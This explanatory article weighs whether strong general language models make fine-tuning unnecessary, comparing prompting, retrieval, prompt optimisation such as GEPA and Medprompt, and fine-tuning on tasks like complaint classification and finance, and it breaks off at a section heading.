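# Will large language models make fine-tuning unnecessary? General-purpose models as platforms, and who profits from them

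## What is fine-tuning, and why might stronger general models make it unnecessary?

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing machine-learning model to one task or field. A bank might fine-tune a model to sort customer complaints, or a hospital might fine-tune one to pick diagnoses out of doctors' notes. For years this was the usual way to get good results from language software. Foundation models, which are large, broadly trained models that can serve many tasks, now do much of the same work from written instructions alone. Some people in the industry therefore expect most companies to give up fine-tuning.

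Whether stronger general models make fine-tuning unnecessary affects who profits. A company with a model trained on its own records has something its rivals lack. If it instead sends instructions to a model that any rival can rent, it has to find its advantage elsewhere, and more of the profit may go to the providers, the companies that make foundation models and sell access to them.

### Pretraining, weights and prompts

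A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next in a sequence. The model's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities. They start as random values, which pretraining adjusts. The training software gives the model a passage, finds the probability p that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers −log p, which is zero when p is one and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

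OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained it on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages. Nobody had to label that text, because the model was trained to predict the next token, which the text already contains.

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to the trained model, which continues it token by token. The prompt affects the output without changing the model's weights, so an instruction in one request has no effect on the next unless the software sends it again.

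### One task done three ways

Suppose a bank wants to sort each incoming complaint into one of its own categories. Ariño de la Rubia (2026) gave students a public version of this task in *Applied Deep Learning*, a graduate course at Central European University in Vienna. It used 113 categories from the complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator.

Zero-shot use means giving the model instructions but no worked examples. *Think Before You Classify* (Roumeliotis, Tselikas and Nasiopoulos, 2025) includes a typical prompt for an easier version of the task with only five broad categories. The prompt describes the model's role, lists the category names, sets the answer format and then gives the complaint. Fourteen models, now old, each classified between 69% and 78% of 1,000 complaints correctly. On the 113 categories, *44% Accuracy Without a Single Training Example*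 (Central European University, 2026) reports 44% accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6, a general model from Anthropic, compared with 0.9% for random guessing. Opus classified every complaint correctly in the category "Fraud or scam" and none in "Deposits and withdrawals", a name that gives little hint of what the regulator files there. The only prompt change that helped was adding a written guide to confusing pairs of categories, which raised accuracy from 36% to 44%.

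Few-shot use, also called in-context learning, puts worked examples in the prompt, such as a few complaints with their correct categories, before the new complaint. The weights still do not change. With 113 categories, two examples of each add 226 complaints to every request. In the Vienna test, using more than two examples per category lowered accuracy.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The students began with ModernBERT-base, a small open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and train further. It has 149 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and turns each complaint into a list of 768 numbers. As the course module *Pretrained Encoders for Classification* explains, a small added network converts that list into 113 scores, one per category, and the highest score is the prediction. During training, the software processes labelled complaints in small batches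 and adjusts the weights after each batch to raise the correct category's score. Three passes over 58,000 labelled complaints took thirty minutes on a free graphics processor and brought accuracy to 56.6%.

Labels help most in categories that have many of them. earino's *Week 6 Vanilla Baseline*, which records a later run on 79,278 complaints, reports 61.1% accuracy overall. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's picks that were right with the share of true cases it found. They averaged 0.61 for the 20 most common categories and 0.12 for the 50 or so rarest.

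### The main kinds of fine-tuning

- Supervised fine-tuning, the kind in the complaint example, trains on inputs paired with correct outputs. A close relative, preference training, uses pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), supervised and then preference training brought a model with 8 billion weights level with, or ahead of, much larger general models on several measures of complaint handling.
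- Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts and no correct answers to copy. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers, recommends it for complex tasks such as medical diagnosis, on condition that experts agree about what a good answer is.
- Continued pretraining repeats the next-token exercise on a field's own unlabelled documents, such as statutes or repair manuals. It suits cases where the model lacks knowledge, which labelled examples do little to supply. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a study of models that choose among fixed answers, scores on general-knowledge tests stayed almost flat however much fine-tuning the models received.
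- Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that the small model gives similar answers at a fraction of the running cost. Ariño de la Rubia's students ended their course by distilling a complaint classifier from a general model that was about 1,000 times as expensive.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper way to do any of these. It freezes the original weights and trains a small added set: where the model has a table of weights W, LoRA uses W + BA, and B and A are two thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the thin tables have a width of 8, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers and leaves 16.8 million alone.

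Providers also fine-tune their own models. A freshly pretrained model only continues text, and it follows instructions dependably only after its provider has trained it on large sets of instructions and responses. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a test that supports this practice. Researchers left one type of task, such as translation, out of the training set, trained a model on the other types, and then tested it zero-shot on the missing one. Large models improved on the missing task, but small ones lacked the spare capacity to do so. A model's zero-shot skill is therefore partly the product of fine-tuning that the provider did once for all its customers. The fine-tuning that may become unnecessary is the further training that a customer adds.

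### From one model per task to examples in a prompt

Before 2020, a company with five language tasks normally trained five models. BERT, which Google released in October 2018, let the company start all five from the same pretrained weights, but each task still needed its own fine-tuned version (Kaliaperumal, 2026, *From BERT to Frontier Agents*). Brown and colleagues wrote that each task usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

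The GPT-3 experiments tested whether examples in a prompt could replace fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 received 32 examples per task in its prompt, and its weights stayed unchanged. It scored 71.8, slightly above a version of BERT fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples (69.0) but well below the best fine-tuned system of the time (89.0). On one of the tasks, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance. The more important finding for what came later was that larger models often benefited more from examples in the prompt.

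In 2021 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3 itself. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI more than doubled the accuracy of two sizes of GPT-3 by training them on 8,000 school mathematics problems.

### The argument against fine-tuning

The case that companies will stop fine-tuning extends the GPT-3 trend in four steps.

1. General models improve on many tasks at once. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, Kaliaperumal lists GPT-3 at 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 at 86.4% in 2023. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, scores rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026.
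2. The gain from task-specific training shrinks as the general model gets better. School mathematics is a clear case: in July 2026 Anthropic reported full marks for Claude Opus 5 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which leaves customers little reason to train a model in arithmetic. *LLM-as-Jev* shows a similar effect across model sizes. Fine-tuning lifted a model with 0.6 billion weights from 22.2% to 60.5% on Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' questions. For models with 4 billion weights, full fine-tuning brought diminishing returns on broad tests and helped only in the business areas it targeted.
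3. Training has fixed costs, and a company must pay them again for each new base model, the model from which it makes its fine-tuned version. Someone has to collect and check examples, run the training and test the result. OpenAI keeps a customer's fine-tuned model running only until it retires the base model underneath.
4. Most companies will therefore stop training and build on a few general models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reid Hoffman, in *AI for the Next Era*, in 2022 that he expected "a small handful" of large models for others to build on, although he also expected startups to tune them.

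Models improve less evenly than step 1 suggests. Kaliaperumal finds that no single model led on every kind of task in mid-2026, partly because providers train their models for particular families of tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model from OpenAI, matched or beat the company's eleven-week-old flagship on most tests of professional work at a fifth of the price. But on recalling details from long documents, it scored 41.3% to the flagship's 81.5%. A company that switches to a newer model can therefore get worse results on the one task it cares about.

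The weakest step in the argument is the claim that fine-tuning adds less as general models improve. This holds for tasks that call for general ability, such as mathematics. It is much less certain for tasks that depend on an organisation's own conventions, because a model can't work out from general ability alone what a regulator chose to file under "Deposits and withdrawals". The Vienna course notes leave the outcome open, and suggest that the fine-tuned model would lose its lead if the next frontier model (one of the most capable foundation models of its time) gained another 15 points.

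Whether prompting can replace fine-tuning depends a good deal on whether someone can write the conventions down. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (Weisser and Lukassen, 2026) covers messages such as "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt", which signals a lost customer for one Swiss telephone company and a new one for the other. That rule fits in a sentence, and with it in the prompt, the best general model did as well as the best specialised decision models, whose F1 scores ran from 0.93 to 0.95. The 113 complaint categories need a long guide, and the one tried in the Vienna course closed 8 points of a gap of about 21.

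Even if the first three steps are correct, they explain only why companies would stop training. Whether there will be only a few general models depends on how providers compete.

### Three claims that people run together

People who say fine-tuning is finished may mean that companies no longer need it to get good results, that it is no longer worth its cost, or that it gives no lasting advantage over competitors. Any of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

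Whether fine-tuning or prompting gives better results has to be tested on particular tasks. Weisser and Lukassen, reviewing earlier research, report that fine-tuned models needed about 100 labelled examples on average to match prompted language models, but could need thousands to beat zero-shot prompting on yes-or-no questions. Those figures come from comparisons with older general models, so the number of examples needed has probably risen.

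A company could accept that fine-tuning gives better answers and still decline to pay for it. *when to fine tune and when not to*, a letter from the online school DeepLearning.AI, argues that many teams that fine-tune could probably get good results with simpler methods, without having to collect training data. When OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service in 2026, it gave a similar reason in an email quoted by the software company Tessl: "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". But *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, warns that weeks of writing prompts and checking outputs can take as much effort as fine-tuning would have.

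A fine-tuned model, however well it works, doesn't protect its owner from rivals if they can soon copy it or rent something as good. Keeper Tax, an early GPT-3 customer that searched bank statements for deductible expenses, was betting that rivals couldn't soon match its model. According to VentureBeat, the company retrained the model every week on cases the model had handled badly, and estimated the improvement at about 1% a week. Companies that do this hope to create a data flywheel, in which use of a product yields data that improve the product and so attract more use.

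The fine-tuned complaint classifier beat Opus 4.6 by 13 points at one eight-hundredth of the cost per prediction, though this is a comparison with one model on one task. The classifier would still give a bank no lasting advantage, because the complaints are public, the base model is free to download and the training takes half an hour.

A company that stops fine-tuning can still use its task-specific data (the examples, labels, documents and usage records from its own work). A bank can use labelled complaints to train a model, but also as worked examples in a prompt, to help an employee write the guide to confusing categories, and to test each new general model before relying on it. OpenAI's guide puts such tests first in its recommended workflow and treats fine-tuning as an optional later step.

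Using data this way helped the startup Logic make a quick decision. By its own account in *Fine-Tuning Is (Probably) A Trap*, it was close to fine-tuning a model to read one customer's messy purchase orders the week a new frontier model came out. Logic ran its existing tests on the new model and switched to it without retraining anything or changing its code. It wrote that 90% accuracy is a failing grade in finance, and it could not have told whether the new model was accurate enough without purchase orders whose correct readings it already knew.

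## What can a company do instead of fine-tuning?

A company can adapt a model to its work without changing the model's weights. It can change the harness, which is the software around the model, including prompts, tools, retrieval, memory and checks. Some of these changes take an afternoon, but others need hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, much as fine-tuning does.

### Writing the rules down

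The cheapest change is to write a clearer instruction. *Codebook LLMs* (2024), a study of language models that classify political texts, gives each category the exact label that the model should return, a definition and, optionally, examples of texts that do and don't fit, with explanations. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses a shorter format for yes-or-no questions: one rule of at most ten words for "yes", one for "no" and one for borderline cases. The rule for "no" keeps similar cases out of the category, and the complaint category "Deposits and withdrawals" needs such a rule.

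First drafts of such rules have gaps, and *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to fix them. Researchers run the model on labelled texts, group its mistakes and look for the cause of each group. Sometimes the model failed to follow a clear rule, or the human labels contradict one another. If the definition has a recurring defect, they rewrite it and compare the old and new versions on labelled texts they had set aside. If the right label depends on a judgment the written rules don't settle, they record the problem and leave the definition unchanged.

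A company can't state a rule in a prompt if nobody has put that rule into words. For example, a bank clerk may send certain card complaints to the fraud team out of habit and be unable to say why. A model can still learn the pattern from complaints the clerk has already sorted, whether they are in a prompt or a training set.

Even a written rule may have less influence than its author expects. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attached each definition to the wrong label and checked whether the models' answers changed to match. Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, followed the swapped definitions on 11% of 1,000 reports about US protests and kept to the original meanings on 56%. Llama 3.3, which is ten times as large, followed the swapped definitions on 24.5% of a smaller sample and kept to the original meanings on 57%.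 The study did not include frontier models, which may follow definitions more closely. Fine-tuning moved two small models towards the original meanings by 5 to 29 points, depending on the task, so a company that changes what its labels mean may find a fine-tuned model harder to redirect with a new instruction.

### Choosing worked examples for each request

A fixed set of examples suits some requests badly, so a company with plenty of labelled cases can have its software pick different ones for each request. The software uses an embedding model, a small program that turns a text into a list of numbers and gives similar texts similar lists. It stores a list for every labelled case, computes one for the new text, and puts the closest matches in the prompt with their labels.

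Mishra and colleagues measured the effect on three classification tasks. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Llama 3.3 reached an F1 score of 0.81 when given the 20 most similar examples and no definitions, compared with 0.70 when given definitions and no examples. On sentences from party manifestos, which are sorted into 49 categories, eight examples raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61. The gain on protest reports was only 0.03. Examples chosen at random made results worse in every comparison.

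They then removed the language model and gave each text the most common label among its nearest examples. This recovered 74% to 93% of the gain Mistral had made with retrieved examples on the manifesto and violence tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came from labels that people had already assigned, about 21,000 of them for the violence reports. A company without such labels can't use this method.

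### Medprompt against a medically trained model

In 2023 Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft challenged the view that medicine needs a specially trained model. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, they compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned on medical questions. Their method, Medprompt, added retrieved examples to GPT-4's prompts.

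1. GPT-4 generates step-by-step reasoning and an answer for each question in a benchmark's training set. The software discards any question where the answer doesn't match the answer key.
2. For each test question, the software retrieves the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most frequent answer wins.

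The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam style) | 86.5 | 90.2 | +3.7 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 81.8 | 82.0 | +0.2 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 72.3 | 79.1 | +6.8 |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 88.7 | 95.8 | +7.1 |
| MMLU medical genetics | 92.0 | 98.0 | +6.0 |
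| MMLU anatomy | 84.4 | 89.6 | +5.2 |
| MMLU professional medicine | 95.2 | 95.2 | 0 |
| MMLU college biology | 95.8 | 97.9 | +2.1 |
| MMLU college medicine | 83.2 | 89.0 | +5.8 |

GPT-4 won on eight of the nine benchmarks, one of them narrowly, and tied on the other. On MedQA, written reasoning added 3.4 points, and voting and worked examples each added 2.2. Choosing similar examples instead of random ones brought a further, smaller gain. The researchers set aside a fifth of each benchmark while they developed the method. GPT-4 averaged slightly higher on those questions (91.3%) than on the rest (90.6%), so they had not simply fitted the prompt to the test.

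*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* describes Medprompt as free of medical expertise. That is true of the procedure, but its worked examples came from each benchmark's training questions, with their correct answers, so GPT-4 also received task-specific data through the prompt.

A year later, a stronger general model made most of the procedure unnecessary. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview the MedQA questions with a plain instruction and no examples, and it scored 96.0%. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make o1-preview reason at length before answering, so the prompt no longer had to supply the reasoning step. Adding five examples lowered its MedQA score, and examples lowered scores on average across the benchmarks. Voting over several runs still raised scores on every benchmark.

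A prompting technique can therefore go out of date much as a fine-tuned model can. Techniques that draw out a model's general ability, such as asking it to write out its reasoning, are most at risk. Examples that show an organisation's own conventions are safer, since general ability doesn't include knowledge of them.

### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. Later models accept hundreds of thousands or even millions, so a company can put a whole labelled data set in the prompt, which is called many-shot learning. In 2024, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues found substantial improvements over a handful of examples on various tasks, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025). *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports that they also found the longest prompt was not always the best.

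*Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined when adding examples to a prompt stops improving accuracy. It tested a Llama model with 8 billion weights on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories. Accuracy rose steadily, then levelled off at 50 to 70 examples per category, or 3,850 to 5,390 examples in every prompt. Shuffling the same examples changed accuracy by 2% to 3%. Choosing examples well helped more than adding more, and the best selection method used only the 77 examples closest to each question. Many-shot prompts also helped with extracting information from documents, but did little for translation.

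The company pays for a long prompt on every call, which gets expensive at high volume. Caching reduces the cost because the provider stores and reuses its computations for the part of the prompt that never changes. Examples chosen afresh for each request can't be cached this way, so Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, combined them with fixed examples. In a prompt with 100 examples, 80 stayed fixed and cached, and 20 changed to match the request. On two of Google's Gemini models, this did as well as or better than the strongest alternative and cut the cost of processing by up to a factor of ten.

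Long prompts can also make answers worse. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens answered questions about documents less accurately at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from the prompt and apply it. Most models solved 25% to 35% of problems with under 4,000 tokens of material and 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000, partly because longer texts contain more to learn. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of difficulty by adding good examples to the prompt while keeping the problems the same. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a prompt with no examples. Newer models may handle long prompts better, though GPT-5.6 Luna's poor recall of long documents suggests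 that some will not.

Fine-tuning has no such limit, because training processes the examples in small batches. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in a prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, the fine-tuned models kept improving while the prompted ones got worse. *OraclePhys* (2026) shows a similar limit in a frontier model. Given 32 solved problems about how loads and damage affect a building's structure, Claude Opus 4.8 did no better than a 30-line formula. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 4,000 solved cases, scored 0.30 higher.

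### Fetching documents when a question arrives

Often the model lacks a fact, such as a price, a contract term or a recent policy change, and retrieval-augmented generation supplies it. Software searches the company's documents for passages relevant to the question, by matching words, comparing embeddings or both, and adds them to the prompt. When someone corrects a document, the next answer can use the correction without further training. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls retrieval the default method for questions about documents that the provider never trained on.

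Answers then depend on the search. If the software fetches the wrong passage, the model will quote it. Even when the passage is right, the model may not follow it if it conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining, according to *FineTuneBench* (2024).

Researchers have long treated retrieval and fine-tuning as rival ways of adding knowledge to a model, and *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) is an early comparison. A newer one, *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), ran the MedQA test on two models with 4 billion weights, one general and one medically fine-tuned, each with and without passages from medical textbooks. The medical model without the passages did significantly better than the general model with them, and the passages did not significantly help either model. We can infer little from this about a company's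 private files, because exam questions draw on published knowledge that a model can learn in training, whereas medical training would not teach it the terms of a particular customer's contract.

Retrieval also does little to change a model's habits. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) studied when an assistant should ask the user to clarify a question, and which possible meanings it should offer. When they had the relevant documents, large models working from instructions, including GPT-4o, mostly offered valid options but left out others that were equally valid. Small Granite models fine-tuned with LoRA were more precise and more complete. One of them kept its lead on questions about banking and telecoms, which were absent from its training data, so it had learned the habit of clarifying and not just the subject matter.

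A prompt changes a model's behaviour only for the request that contains it, so the company has to send the same guidance every time. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), from Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning, says that prompts and retrieval "do not change model behavior". That is too strong, because when Mishra and colleagues changed the labels on retrieved examples, the models' answers changed with them.

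### Letting software rewrite the prompt

Finding the right wording for a prompt by hand is slow, and several programs now automate it. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses a language model to diagnose failures and rewrite the prompt. The user supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of tasks and a scoring program that can also return written comments, such as a compiler's error message. GEPA sets some tasks aside for validation and then proceeds as follows.

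1. It scores the starting prompt on every validation task and puts it in a pool.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool to improve. Prompts that hold the top score on many validation tasks have a better chance of selection, and GEPA ignores any prompt that another one beats across the board.
3. It runs the chosen prompt on three of the remaining tasks and records the model's reasoning, its output, the scores and the comments.
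4. It gives these records to a language model with an instruction to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
5. It runs the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the score has improved, the new prompt goes into the pool and GEPA scores it on all the validation tasks.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it reaches a set number of trials, then returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

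Step 2 keeps prompts that are mediocre overall but best at something. When the researchers instead always improved the best overall prompt, the average gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1.

In one system that searches Wikipedia in several steps, the starting prompt was a single line asking for a search query. GEPA turned it into a page of advice. One tip was to name the wider region in the next query when the question is about that region but the first document gives only the population of a small parish.

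The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rates each answer relative to other answers to the same task. Both started from Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. GRPO used 24,000 scored attempts per task.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
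| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six tasks and about six points higher on average. Most of that lead comes from the two tasks that involve searching for documents. The researchers' headline figure of 35 times fewer trials comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 trials GEPA took to find its best prompt. Over whole runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer trials.

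The comparison does not settle whether prompts beat training in general. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, which may mean the training set-up suited those tasks poorly. The experiment also covers only one small model, and some data sets were tiny, such as AIME, where each method had 45 problems to learn from.

The practical advantages are clearer. GEPA needs no access to weights, so it works on models that a company can only rent. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini from 53.0 to 65.2, and the runs for all six tasks cost $86. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 mini without changes, raising its average by 9 points. A company can't transfer fine-tuned weights to a different base model in this way, so optimising prompts instead saves it some of the work of starting again with each new model.

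Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, repeated the test on two newer models that reason before they answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 mathematics problems, GEPA raised the share of correct answers from 85% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 83% to 90% for Qwen. It did not improve results on HotpotQA. Their version gave the model ten paragraphs that included the evidence, so it did not have to search, which probably left less for a better prompt to fix.

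They also explain why an optimiser can appear to succeed when it hasn't. Suppose it tries k prompts on n validation tasks and keeps the best. Even if none is better than the original, luck alone will produce an apparent gain of roughly (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k), where σ is the standard deviation of the score differences between a new prompt and the old one. With 100 tasks, nine prompts and a σ of 0.181, that comes to 3.8 points. GEPA's apparent gain for DeepSeek on HotpotQA was 1.3 points, and it vanished on new questions. SkillOpt, a rival program that edits a separate document of instructions, raised Qwen's F1 from 0.62 to 0.78 on the validation questions, but on new ones F1 fell 3 points below the original. Before trusting an optimised prompt, a company therefore needs to test it on a good number of labelled cases that the optimiser has never used.

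A better prompt can't always close a gap in skill either. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a new prompt from GEPA significantly raised Qwen3-8B's rating at noughts and crosses, but the model still fell well short of one_step, another player in the study. Its play also became less varied. Against one opponent, the number of different games it played in 200 fell from 96 to 6.

### Tools and checks

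A harness can also catch mistakes after the model makes them. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a specialised AMD chip, giving it compiler errors and speed measurements over up to ten attempts. The programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average, or 16.33% with retrieval from technical manuals. A prompt optimised by GEPA using the manuals reached 26.85% without retrieval at run time, but it was optimised on the same programming tasks used to test it.

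Where no compiler exists, a second model can check the work. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a reviewer model gives feedback on another model's tool calls (requests to outside software). GEPA improved the reviewer's prompt, raising accuracy from 91.0% to 92.5% in cases where a tool applied and from 87.6% to 90.4% where none did. It also lengthened the prompt from 358 tokens to 1,599, which the reviewer must process at every check.

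Checks work best when the software can detect errors by itself. A compiler rejects faulty code, and an accounting program can test whether an invoice adds up. Neither can check whether a complaint belongs under "Deposits and withdrawals", so the company needs past complaints labelled with the correct category to check that.

### Where the company's data go

Nearly all these substitutes draw on the same task-specific data as fine-tuning. GEPA used 150 tasks for feedback and 300 for validation on HotpotQA, and it instructs the rewriting model to copy niche facts about the task into the new prompt. Retrieval needs current, correct documents. Even plain instructions have to be tested on labelled cases. A company with 500 labelled cases has to decide whether to use them for developing a prompt or for training.

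Data are easier to change when a company keeps them outside the model's weights. A bank can correct a mislabelled complaint in its store of examples before the next request, whereas a model fine-tuned on the error stays affected until someone retrains it. The bank can also use the same store with another provider's model. But OpenAI's list of the benefits of fine-tuning includes shorter prompts and the ability to train on sensitive data without putting examples in every request.

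Companies that have never recorded their decisions have little to put in a prompt or a training set. Their first job is to have experienced staff label a few hundred real cases and discuss the ones they disagree on.

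## How do general models compare with fine-tuned ones on the same tasks?

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In March 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, presented a language model with 50 billion weights that it had trained from scratch for finance. Bloomberg chose a specialised model because such models had beaten general ones in science and medicine, and because most of its own uses were in finance (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023, *BloombergGPT*). About half of the training text, 363 billion tokens, was financial. On finance tasks the model clearly beat the general models Bloomberg compared it with, including some much larger ones. According to *FinGPT* (2023), training it took 650,000 hours of processor time, worth about $2.67 million.

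Within months, a general model had overtaken BloombergGPT. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on eight public sets of finance tasks. The table compares GPT-4's best score with BloombergGPT's published score and the score of a small model trained on labelled examples of the task. The last two rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the others give F1 multiplied by 100.

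| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment about particular topics in headlines and posts | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sentiment of tweets about shares | no score | 72 | 72 |
| Sorting headlines about commodity prices | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Finding relations in company filings | no score | 47 | 56 |
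| Questions that need calculation | no score | 78 | 69 |
| The same, in a conversation | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 scored higher than Bloomberg's model on four of the five datasets where both had scores, even though OpenAI had not built it for finance and Bloomberg had collected financial documents for forty years and spent millions on training. This seemed to count against specialised models. *FinGPT* added that markets change quickly, so a model like Bloomberg's soon needs expensive retraining.

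But we can learn little about fine-tuning from comparing BloombergGPT with GPT-4, because both worked from prompts and nobody had trained either model on labels for these tasks. Bloomberg's data were also less exclusive than they sound. Its own articles and analyses made up 0.7% of the training text, while web pages chosen for their financial content made up 42%, and a general model's provider could collect many of those pages too. Li and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 may have done better simply because it was larger.

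The last column is relevant to a company deciding whether to fine-tune. GPT-4 scored higher than the small trained models on five datasets, by two points or less on the three sentiment tasks and by a clear margin on calculation. It trailed by 9 to 26 points on headlines, names and relations, and one of the models that beat it was the much older BERT. Li and colleagues recommended general models for the simpler tasks and fine-tuning for those that involve extracting structured information from text.

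### Replacing the models in 24 published papers

Most comparisons cover one task, and the researchers who built the fine-tuned model often choose the prompt for the general one. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) covered many tasks in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* They screened 18,201 papers from four leading language-technology conferences and, before seeing any model output, picked 24 to cover different fields and kinds of answer. They expected 15 of these to be hard. In each paper, they replaced the model that chose the label, score or ranking with Jev and kept the test data, label definitions and scoring method. This gave 46 English test sets.

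Jev is a decision model from TypeSafe. A user sends it a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and it returns a probability for each answer. The user doesn't have to train anything. To test whether Jev could replace a paper's method, Šuppa and Kopčan wrote each question from that paper's instructions and definitions and gave no worked examples. They counted a replacement as successful if Jev scored no more than half a point below the paper's method.

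Jev replaced the original method on 12 of the 46 test sets. Most of these involved a single judgment with plain labels, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, where Jev scored 77.4 to the paper's 65.7. It also sorted research papers into 53 subjects more accurately (79.0% to 70.2%). It did badly at marking essays by learners of English, scoring 20.6 for agreement with human markers, compared with 69.1 for the trained method.

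Jev's success depended heavily on whether the original method had learned from the paper's labels. Jev replaced the original method on all eight test sets where it had not learned from those labels, but on only four of the 38 where it had. In two of those four, the original method had learned from just a small sample of the labels.

A cut-off of half a point doesn't account for chance, so Šuppa and Kopčan also resampled Jev's test items to see which differences were larger than noise. By that standard, Jev was better than the published score on 8 test sets and worse on 30, and the differences on the other 8 were within the noise. Rival decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft each fell in the same broad group as Jev on at least 37 of 45 test sets, so the failures aren't specific to one product.

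### The rules that annotators never wrote down

Šuppa and Kopčan looked for the main cause of each of Jev's 34 shortfalls. They attributed 18 to annotation conventions, which are rules that the annotators followed but that the label's name leaves out. In one data set of hateful posts, for example, the annotators also used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev followed the literal meaning of the name and applied the label to 85 of the test posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. A model trained on labelled posts can learn the wider meaning from the examples.

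The count of 18 is less reliable than it looks, because an AI model drafted the causes and one of the researchers checked them. The researchers therefore tested the explanation directly. They took 65 sentences that stated a convention from later, reworked versions of the questions and added them to the originals. Scores rose by 2.5 points on average, compared with 14.4 points for the fully reworked questions. Conventions that can be stated in a sentence are therefore part of the problem, but probably a minor part.

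Very large label sets caused another four shortfalls. In one task, Jev had to match descriptions of cyberattacks to 737 catalogued techniques. Its first choice was right 44% of the time, compared with 77% for the trained method. Jev had only the name and a description of each technique, whereas the trained model had seen examples. Jev did not match the original method on any of the five test sets with more than 300 labels. The causes of eleven shortfalls were mixed or unclear.

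### Giving both sides the same 500 labels

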